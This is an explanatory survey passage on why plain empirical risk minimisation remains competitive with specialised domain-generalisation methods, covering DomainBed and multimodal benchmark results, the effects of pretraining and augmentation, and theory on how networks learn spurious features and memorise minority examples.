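# Why plain training remains competitive under distribution shift: the roles of pretraining and data augmentation

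## What is plain training, and what is it compared with?

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, for instance "tumour" or "no tumour" to an image of tissue. Engineers train it on labelled examples and then apply it to new inputs. Under distribution shift, the new inputs differ from the training examples because they come from, say, another hospital, another camera or a later year, and accuracy usually falls. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to limit this fall. The baseline for all of them is plain training, which takes no account of the shift.

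Accuracy can fall by more than 20 percentage points under distribution shift. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals. The network was right on 93.2% of held-out patches from the same slides, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital absent from training. The main cause is probably that hospitals stain their slides differently. Harder slides do not explain the gap, because accuracy on nine of the new hospital's ten slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9% when the researchers moved the tenth into the training set.

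Koh and colleagues had trained this network by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for plain training. It starts from a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$, a number that grows as the prediction $f(x)$ departs from the correct label $y$. Ideally one would minimise the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs. That distribution is unknown, so ERM minimises the average over the $n$ training examples, the empirical risk:

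$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Each example has the same weight, and the formula has no term for hospitals or any other source of variation. A low average is good evidence of low error on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that every use of ERM depends on this assumption and that nobody can test it in advance.

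### Kinds of shift

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels to illustrate one way the assumption can fail. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A network can reach a low training loss by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then mislabels a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label both in training and afterwards, while the landscape is a spurious feature because it does so only in training. Training photographs of cows on sand form a minority group, which is a group of training examples whose spurious feature points to the wrong label.

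*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of shift, using coloured shapes as an example. The task is to name the shape, and at test time every combination of shape and colour is equally common.

- Under a spurious correlation, colour and shape go together in training, so that most ellipses are blue and most hearts red.
- Under low-data drift, some values are rare: the training set holds only a handful of red shapes of any kind. Under-represented groups of people or regions are the practical case.
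- Under unseen data shift, red never occurs in training at all. A new hospital is an unseen domain in this sense.

Koh and colleagues express the last two with one formula. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution $P_d$. The training distribution is $\sum_d q_d P_d$ with weights $q_d$, and the test distribution has different weights. If every test domain has some weight in training, the shift is in-support, and familiar kinds of input only become more or less frequent. If the test domains had zero weight in training, the test data may include inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, which is an out-of-support shift. Training on several domains and testing on one that was absent is called domain generalisation. The boundary between in-support and out-of-support shifts is not sharp, since a domain may be present in training but very rare.

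The measure of accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. Researchers usually report average accuracy on an unseen domain, but an average would hide poor accuracy on minority groups, so when studying those groups they report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Seven image datasets recur in this literature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and divided both it and the existing CelebA dataset into groups in the same way. Camelyon17, FMoW and iWildCam belong to WILDS. PACS and DomainNet are older datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included in DomainBed, their software for comparing methods.

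| Dataset | Task | What shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird, in bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds | Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land; the score is worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair, in photographs of celebrities | Hair colour correlates with gender, and blond men are rare |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour, in about 450,000 tissue patches | The test hospital is new |
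| FMoW | One of 62 building or land-use types, in satellite images | Test images are from later years; the score is accuracy in the worst world region |
| iWildCam | One of 182 classes (animal species or "empty"), in photographs from automatic cameras | The test cameras are new |
| PACS | One of 7 classes, in 9,991 images | One of four styles (art, cartoon, photo, sketch) is absent from training |
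| DomainNet | One of 345 classes, in 586,575 images | One of six styles is absent from training |

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its distribution shift substantially reduced ERM's performance, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often shifts reduce performance.

### Methods designed for shift

Specialised methods keep the training loss but change how it is combined across groups or domains, or add a penalty to it. ERM needs only inputs and labels, while the four methods that appear most often in comparisons also need a group or domain label for each training example.

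**GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average over all examples with the average in the worst group:

$$\min_f \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups whose current loss is high. It needs group labels in training but not at test time. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the two objectives no longer differ. They therefore combine GroupDRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights.

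**IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) treats the network as two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that turns the input into features and a classifier $w$ on top. The aim is a representation for which one and the same classifier is optimal in every domain. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The best use of the background then differs between the countries, while the best use of the animal's shape does not, so a representation that keeps only shape meets the condition. Solving this exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty, where $R^e$ is the risk in domain $e$ and $w$ shrinks to a single number fixed at 1:

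$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The gradient is zero when scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that domain. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to ordinary accuracy.

**CORAL** (correlation alignment) adds a penalty on differences between the feature statistics of two domains. In the version by Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, the penalty for features of dimension $d$ is

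$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\left\| C_S - C_T \right\|_F^2$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the features in the two domains and the norm sums the squared differences of their entries. The versions in WILDS and DomainBed match the means as well.

**DANN** (domain-adversarial neural network) has a similar goal but uses a second classifier. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) feed the same features to a label predictor and a domain classifier, which predicts which domain an input came from. Each is trained to lower its own error, but a layer between the features and the domain classifier reverses the sign of the gradient passed back to the features, so they change in the direction that makes the domain harder to identify. The method is based on a theorem that bounds the error on the target domain by the sum of the error on the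 source domain, a measure of how well a classifier can separate the two domains, and a remainder that is small only if some single classifier does well on both.

Sun and Saenko, and Ganin and colleagues, designed their methods for domain adaptation, where unlabelled data from the target domain are available during training. In domain generalisation, no target data are available, so researchers align the training domains with one another, hoping that the alignment extends to the unseen target domain. Arjovsky and colleagues also object to alignment itself, because the distribution of a core feature can differ between domains, and forcing it to match then imposes the wrong kind of invariance.

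### Pretraining and augmentation

Training with any of these objectives, including ERM, can start from random weights or from a pretrained network, called the backbone. Pretraining means training on a large general dataset before the task at hand, and it has three common forms.

Supervised pretraining uses human labels, most often those of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and the larger version has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the training task comes from the images themselves. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses two such methods, MoCo, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture, and MAE, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture.

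Image-text pretraining uses captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and texts to vectors in a shared space. From a batch of $N$ pairs, training computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ to every text $j$. For each image the loss is

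$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

with a matching term for each text and a learned constant $\tau$. Minimising it pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from the other $N-1$. ImageNet labels tie a network to a fixed list of classes, whereas a caption can mention anything.

There are several ways to use a pretrained network on a new task. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights. A linear probe keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the network's features. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), for example, trains a logistic regression on the output of CLIP's image encoder. Zero-shot use involves no training on the task. CLIP's text encoder turns the name or a short description of each class into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose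 vector is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, in this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels. It replaces $x_i$ in the formula for the empirical risk with $t(x_i)$, where $t$ is a new random transformation each time the example is used. A typical recipe, used in DomainBed, crops images to random sizes and shapes, flips some horizontally, randomly changes their colours, and converts one in ten to grey. Mixup, a stronger variant, blends two images and their labels. Some researchers train a generative model to alter the images, for example to redraw a tissue patch as if another hospital had stained it. Wiles and colleagues test both learned and ordinary augmentation.

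### What "ERM" usually contains

Papers on distribution shift seldom report results for ERM exactly as the formula defines it, with nothing added. Liu and colleagues call fine-tuning a pretrained model the field's de facto setting. In DomainBed, "ERM" on the datasets of photographs and drawings means a ResNet-50 that is pretrained on ImageNet, given a new final layer, and fine-tuned with the augmentations above. Sagawa and colleagues also fine-tune a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the ERM baseline for iWildCam starts from ImageNet weights too.

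Camelyon17 is an exception. Koh and colleagues trained its baseline network from scratch, and they keep a separate leaderboard for entries that use pretraining or colour augmentation so that those contributions can be distinguished. However, Liu and colleagues list Camelyon17 among the datasets whose standard baseline is pretrained, which contradicts Koh and colleagues' description.

Sometimes "ERM" also includes group-balanced batches. On Waterbirds and DomainNet, Liu and colleagues fill each training batch with equal numbers from every group, which they describe as common practice. With $m$ groups the quantity minimised is then

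$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and this is no longer the empirical risk. The smallest Waterbirds group, 56 of 4,795 training examples, gets a quarter of the total weight, about 21 times its natural share. Such a baseline also uses group labels, which ERM supposedly does without. In WILDS the imbalance runs the other way. There the CORAL and IRM runs draw equally from each domain and the ERM runs do not, and Koh and colleagues credit this resampling for the gains of CORAL and IRM on a dataset of online comments.

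Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no rival beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. Every method in their comparison used the same backbone and the same augmentation, so the experiment isolates the training objective but cannot show how much of ERM's strength comes from those shared ingredients. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning account for much of their baseline's lead over earlier published results, but they do not list pretraining as a cause.

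Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation among the methods to be compared with a baseline, whereas DomainBed includes both in ERM. Their baseline samples rarer combinations of attributes more often. They conclude that the field has made progress over ERM, with large gains in many cases from pretraining and augmentation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as ERM, but not entirely, because Wiles and colleagues also find that domain-generalisation algorithms help on certain datasets and under certain shifts.

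## How does plain training fare when every method is tuned alike?

The claim that ERM keeps up with specialised methods dates to July 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the first results from DomainBed. Until then, researchers had tested each new domain-generalisation method with their own choice of datasets, network and tuning procedure. Some papers did not explain how the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) were chosen. Readers could not rule out that test accuracy had guided the choice, and an apparent difference between methods could have come from tuning.

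### The DomainBed experiment

DomainBed contains seven datasets. In Office-Home (15,588 images in 65 classes), PACS and DomainNet, the domains are styles of picture. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The other two datasets use handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST colours them in a way that correlates with the label.

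Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the unseen test domain. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, so ERM got as many attempts as every other method. The search covered settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate and batch size, and settings specific to one method, such as $\lambda$ in IRM. They ran the whole study three times, each time with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. The 2020 version compared nine algorithms and required training 45,900 networks, while the version published in 2021 compared fourteen, including ERM, and required training 58,000. A longer search would probably have changed little. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 combinations instead of 20, ERM scored 85.2% on PACS, compared with 85.5% before.

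### Choosing a model without test data

Twenty attempts produce twenty networks, and someone has to pick one. Normally one would take the network with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which consists of held-out examples from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation no such examples are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the network that is most accurate on it. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
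- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with one of the training domains missing, measures accuracy on the missing one, and averages over all such choices. The best hyperparameters then serve for a final run on all training domains. The assumption here is that the test domain is one more draw from the same population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation**, also called the oracle, uses held-out examples from the test domain. It is not a legitimate way to compare methods for unseen domains, but it indicates how much accuracy the other two rules leave unused.

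ERM's accuracy averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% with oracle selection. On Terra Incognita, it was 46.1% with training-domain validation and 53.0% with oracle selection.

Colored MNIST shows why choosing a model is hard. In two of its domains, colour agrees with the label in about 90% and 80% of examples, and in the third it disagrees in about 90%. The digit's shape predicts the label about 75% of the time in every domain. When the third domain is the test domain, a network that relies on colour does best on the validation data and fails on the test data. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 10.0% on that domain and IRM 10.2%. With oracle selection, they scored 28.7% and 58.5%. So IRM's search included networks that relied less on colour, but selecting by accuracy on the training domains missed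 them.

Model selection remains a problem. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. For their most elaborate combinations of methods, they compared the checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) selected using source data with the one that did best on the test domain. Selection on source data recovered 53% of the available gain when the test domain was a new dataset, and only 26% when it was a new phone position on the body.

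### What DomainBed found

In the 2020 version, ERM beat the best earlier results on PACS (85.7% to 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% to 65.5%). Its lead over earlier results had narrowed by publication. ERM scored 85.5% on PACS and 66.5% on Office-Home in the new runs, and a newer method, RSC, which suppresses the most active features during training, had reached 87.8% on PACS. Averaged over the four datasets with earlier results, ERM scored 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the best competitor on each.

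RSC's advantage did not survive equal conditions, however. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it themselves, it scored 85.2% on PACS, slightly below ERM, and even with the oracle it reached only 86.2%. The comparison under equal conditions is therefore more informative than the one with published numbers. These are the averages over all seven datasets for ERM and the four specialised methods described earlier:

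| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

With training-domain validation, four of the thirteen specialised methods scored above ERM and nine below. CORAL came first, 0.9 points ahead of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though with three repetitions such a test can easily miss a modest difference. CORAL has the highest average under all three rules and beats ERM on Office-Home by at least two points each time, so a small real advantage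 seems plausible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL.

The near-tie also arises partly because most of the specialised methods behave like ERM when the weight on their penalty is close to zero, so a fair search can make up for a useless penalty by choosing a very small weight. The results are thus evidence that the penalties add little on these datasets. They do not show that every method is harmless, since GroupDRO reached only 33.3% on DomainNet, against ERM's 40.9%.

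The results also do not extend to every kind of shift. GroupDRO, for instance, targets worst-group accuracy, which DomainBed does not measure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that a negative claim like this holds only for the setting in which it is tested. They question their own datasets too, pointing out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

### Network size and augmentation in DomainBed

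On its five datasets of ordinary images, DomainBed's ERM uses the pretrained ResNet-50 and the augmentations described earlier. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used ResNet-18, a smaller network. For the published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied the network and the augmentation separately, choosing models by training-domain validation:

| Network and augmentation | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
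|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50, none | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |

Across these five datasets, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 adds about five points on average, and augmentation adds about 0.7. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give 3.7 and 0.5 because their averages include the two datasets of digits, where neither the network nor the augmentation varied. By either average, the larger network made several times as much difference as replacing ERM with CORAL. A method tested on ResNet-50 could easily have seemed better than a baseline tested on ResNet-18.

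Augmentation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between datasets. It added about five points on Terra Incognita with either network and 2.3 on PACS with ResNet-50, but slightly lowered accuracy on Office-Home and DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that augmentation helps most when the transformations happen to cancel the features that vary from domain to domain. The experiment also understates the total effect of augmentation, because both ImageNet networks had already been pretrained with it.

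All four versions start from ImageNet weights, so the experiment does not measure what pretraining contributes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hypothesise that a pretrained network's accuracy on new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet. Later studies test this by varying the backbone. Other researchers have strengthened the baseline with ERM++, a recipe that uses better initialisation and training procedures.

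### Video, sound, text and vibration

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, carried out a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, pits ERM against eight specialised methods on 95 combinations of training and test domains, for which they trained 7,402 networks. It covers three tasks:

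- **Action recognition.** EPIC-Kitchens has eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, recorded from the wearer's viewpoint in three kitchens. HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters. The networks process video, audio and optical flow, which is the motion between frames.
- **Sentiment analysis.** The networks judge from video, audio and text whether a speaker is positive or negative, and the domains are two English datasets and a Chinese one.
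- **Fault diagnosis.** In the HUST Motor dataset, the networks recognise six conditions of an electric motor from vibration and sound, and each domain is a different rotational speed.

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only "marginal improvements" over ERM. Their results with several training domains support this conclusion for some tasks but not others. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on the target domain itself, as an estimate of the achievable accuracy.

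| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Gap | Trained on target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 0.97 | 75.22 |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 2.02 | 92.81 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| Fault diagnosis | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 8.33 | 99.87 |

"Marginal" is a fair description of the gap on sentiment analysis, where four of the eight methods beat ERM, four did worse, and MOOSA's lead comes entirely from the Chinese test set. On HAC, the gap is about as large as the standard deviation across random seeds, which was 1.59 points for ERM and 1.26 for MOOSA. The gaps on EPIC-Kitchens and fault diagnosis, five and eight points, are not marginal, and seven of the eight specialised methods beat ERM on each.

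These gaps overstate the benefit a user could count on, for two reasons. First, they compare ERM with whichever method scored best on each task, which a user could not know in advance. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens, came last on fault diagnosis, below ERM. MOOSA is a better candidate because it beats ERM in all four rows, but it fell below ERM on both action datasets when Dong and colleagues replaced the video and audio networks with transformers, a different type of network. Second, each method was allowed its default settings and ten random alternatives, but the hyperparameters listed for the search belong only to the eight specialised methods. The learning rate and batch size were the same for all methods, so ERM had nothing to tune. Dong and colleagues argue that insufficient tuning would handicap every method equally, but DomainBed gave ERM its own hyperparameter search.

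The largest gap occurs on fault diagnosis, the task with the least pretraining. Dong and colleagues used a small four-layer network for it and mention no pretrained backbone. For action recognition, the video network was pretrained on Kinetics-400, a collection of labelled action videos, and the audio network on VGGSound, a collection of sound clips. For sentiment, the text features came from the pretrained language model BERT. This pattern fits the idea that pretraining provides much of the benefit that specialised methods would otherwise add.

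The pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in their inputs, their shifts and their room for improvement. On fault diagnosis, ERM is 30 points below a network trained on the target domain, and the best method closes 28% of that distance. On EPIC-Kitchens, where the backbones are pretrained, the best method closes 45% of a much smaller distance. The gap on EPIC-Kitchens also depends on the backbone, since it shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69 with the transformers. Stronger features alone don't explain this, because both ERM and MBCD were less accurate with the transformers.

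A lack of pretraining, however, is evidently not enough to give specialised objectives an advantage. In Napoli and Borin's experiments with another kind of sensor data, from phones, the networks started from random weights, yet the twelve alternative training objectives rarely beat ERM consistently. Self-supervised pretraining helped only in certain settings, and changes to the network's architecture gave the clearest gains of any single ingredient.

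Training ERM on more varied data raised accuracy more than any change of method did. On EPIC-Kitchens, Dong and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy from 51.25% to 59.78% by training on two kitchens instead of one. That is a gain of 8.5 points, compared with 5.1 from switching to MBCD. On fault diagnosis, going from one motor speed to three added 27 points. These comparisons do not separate variety from quantity, since adding domains also adds examples.

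Methods that were more accurate on clean data were not always more accurate on degraded inputs. On HAC, SimMMDG beat ERM by almost two points on clean data, but when the test videos were out of focus, it scored 57.99% and ERM scored 60.14%. Removing the video reduced ERM's accuracy from 68.93% to 28.54%. Dong and colleagues then trained ERM while randomly hiding one kind of input, a form of data augmentation. This raised its accuracy on sound alone to 32.68% and hardly changed its accuracy with both inputs.

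### Zero-shot models on the same tasks

Dong and colleagues also tested three versions of CLIP and two of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, without training them on the benchmark's source domains. On HAC, the largest CLIP model reached 91.08%, over 20 points more than the best specialised method and close to the 92.81% of the network trained on the target domain. CLIP's smallest version, built on a ResNet-50, scored 77.64%, still above every specialised method. On this dataset, the choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the choice of training objective, although the networks compared differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data.

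The order was reversed on EPIC-Kitchens, where the best zero-shot model, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, reached 39.71%, against 59.78% for ERM and 64.87% for MBCD. Recognising a running cartoon character is close to what a model learns from captioned web images, whereas telling "put" from "take" in first-person video requires finer distinctions. CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL also have no native support for raw audio, optical flow or vibration signals, so Dong and colleagues could not use them as an alternative for fault diagnosis.

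## Why does plain training rely on spurious features and memorise the exceptions?

ERM achieves good average accuracy on DomainBed but often fails on minority groups. *The Silent Majority* reports that a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA correctly labelled 99.86% of non-blond men but only 36.99% of blond men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Large networks often classify even such rare training images correctly, so the failure becomes visible only on new images.

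### The network learns the spurious feature first

ERM lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which means changing the weights in many small steps. For a linear classifier with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1 and predicted probabilities $p_i$, each step follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

so every example changes the weights in proportion to its current error. At the start of training all the errors are large. In Waterbirds the background agrees with the label in 95% of images, and these images all move the weight on the background in the same direction.

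Fazla and Hashemi (2026) observed the result in a ResNet-50 in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Every few passes through Waterbirds, they gave the network its training images of landbirds on land in three versions: the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's scores for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone. A cut-out bird is an unusual input for a network trained on whole photographs, which may explain part of the delay.

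Fazla and Hashemi also derive a condition under which the spurious feature comes first:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of training examples in the majority groups, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. When the condition holds, the expected loss is, for an initial period, below $\log 2$ on majority examples and above it on minority examples. A fifty-fifty guess has a loss of $\log 2$, so the network at first does worse than guessing on the minority. In Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. With equal groups, the left-hand side is zero and the condition cannot hold. The proof uses a simplified model of the data and a linear approximation to network training. It also does not strictly define "strength", so the condition is hard to check on real images.

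### Memorisation removes the remaining loss

Once the network fits the majority, $p_i - y_i$ is close to zero for those examples and they contribute little to the gradient. Most of the remaining loss comes from the minority group, where the background leads to confident wrong predictions. The network can reduce this loss by relying more on the bird, which helps with all minority images at once. It can also fit each image separately using details found only in that image, such as an oddly shaped branch. If it memorises them this way, the errors become small on all the training examples, the gradient almost vanishes, and further training does little to increase the network's reliance on the bird.

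In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the GroupDRO paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the role of memorisation by varying model size. They gave every group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Networks large enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group test error above 60%.

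The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% in models with zero training error. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

This result depends on the equal weighting. With ordinary ERM, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size, so memorisation is not the only reason ERM fails on minority groups. A small model trained by ERM misclassifies many minority training examples because they hardly affect the average loss, while a large model fits them in a way that does not generalise to new images.

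### Which solution has the lowest cost?

A large model can reach zero training error in many ways. For example, it can learn the core feature and memorise the few examples for which that feature predicts the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In their simulations with 3,000 artificial examples, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

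They prove a version of this idea for a linear model whose input has three parts: a core feature, a spurious feature and a long vector of random noise that differs for each example. If some linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the smallest-norm weight vector $w$ for which $y_i\, w \cdot x_i \geq 1$ on every example, with labels $y_i$ now written as $+1$ and $-1$.

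The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular when they are long enough. Adding a multiple $\alpha_i$ of one example's noise vector to $w$ therefore changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other. This is what memorisation means in the model, and each memorised example adds roughly $\alpha_i^2 \sigma^2$ to the squared norm of $w$, where $\sigma^2$ is the squared length of a noise vector. For solutions that use only one of the two features, Sagawa and colleagues obtain these bounds, with positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$:

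$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \leq c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

A solution based on the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples, whereas one based on a noisy core feature has to memorise a constant share of all $n$ examples. If the minority is small enough, the spurious solution has the smaller norm and gradient descent converges to it. Giving the minority more weight in the loss does not change which solution has the smallest norm, so equal weighting stopped helping once the models reached zero training error.

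The full theorem also covers solutions that mix the two features. It shows that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but only when there are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example. The ratio in Waterbirds is 19 to 1, so the theorem supports the reasoning but doesn't apply to that dataset.

### Counting the exceptions in Waterbirds

Liu and colleagues report that the background matches the bird in 3,498 landbird images and 1,057 waterbird images in the Waterbirds training set. It does not match in 184 landbird images and 56 waterbird images, so a rule based on the background gets 240 of the 4,795 images (5.0%) wrong. The error rate of a rule based on the bird depends on how often the network misreads the bird. The misreading rates below are illustrative, not measured.

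| Rule | Images left to memorise |
|---|---|
| Background | 240 |
| Bird, misread in 10% of images | about 480 |
| Bird, misread in 5% of images | about 240 |
| Bird, misread in 2% of images | about 96 |

If the bird rule gets 10% of the images wrong, the background rule leaves fewer images to memorise, but if that error rate falls to 2%, the bird rule leaves fewer. Pretraining can therefore change which rule ERM learns by making the bird easier to recognise.

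The count assumes that the network identifies every background correctly. If it misidentified 3% of them, the background rule would leave about 369 images to memorise, and the break-even point would move from 5.0% to 7.7%. The count also assumes that every exception takes the same amount of memorisation, which is false even in the linear model. In the spurious solution that Sagawa and colleagues construct, the noise has to cancel the misleading feature before it can produce the right answer, so a minority example takes about seven times as much memorisation as an example whose features favour neither label.

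In CelebA, gender alone predicts hair colour poorly because most of the women are not blond. Labelling all women blond and all men not blond would misclassify 73,016 training images (45%). But labelling all men not blond would misclassify only 1,387 of the 68,261 men (2.0%). A network that misclassifies the hair colour of more than 2% of men would therefore have fewer images to memorise if it labelled all men not blond and used hair colour only for women.

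If models rely on the spurious rule because the majority is so large, removing majority images should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded images until every group was as small as the smallest one. For Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, half of which are exceptions to the background rule. When they trained on the reduced data with the plain average loss, larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with the groups weighted equally. This is strong evidence that the majority fraction matters, because the smaller training set contained no new minority images.

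### A perfect core feature can still lose

By the count alone, a core feature that the network never misreads should always win, since it leaves nothing to memorise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that it can lose. In their linear example the input is

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

The core feature is the label $y$ itself. The spurious feature $z$ agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and the factor $B = 10$ makes it ten times as large as the core feature. The rest, $\delta$, is a vector of 298 random numbers. Puli and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which $z$ agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data and less than 40% on the test data.

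The explanation again lies in the norm of the weights. A feature that is ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect on the prediction, so it adds a hundredth as much to the squared norm. The exceptions still have to be memorised, but this becomes cheaper as the noise gains dimensions. Puli and colleagues prove that the spurious feature outweighs the perfect core feature, with high probability, if

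$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \geq C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

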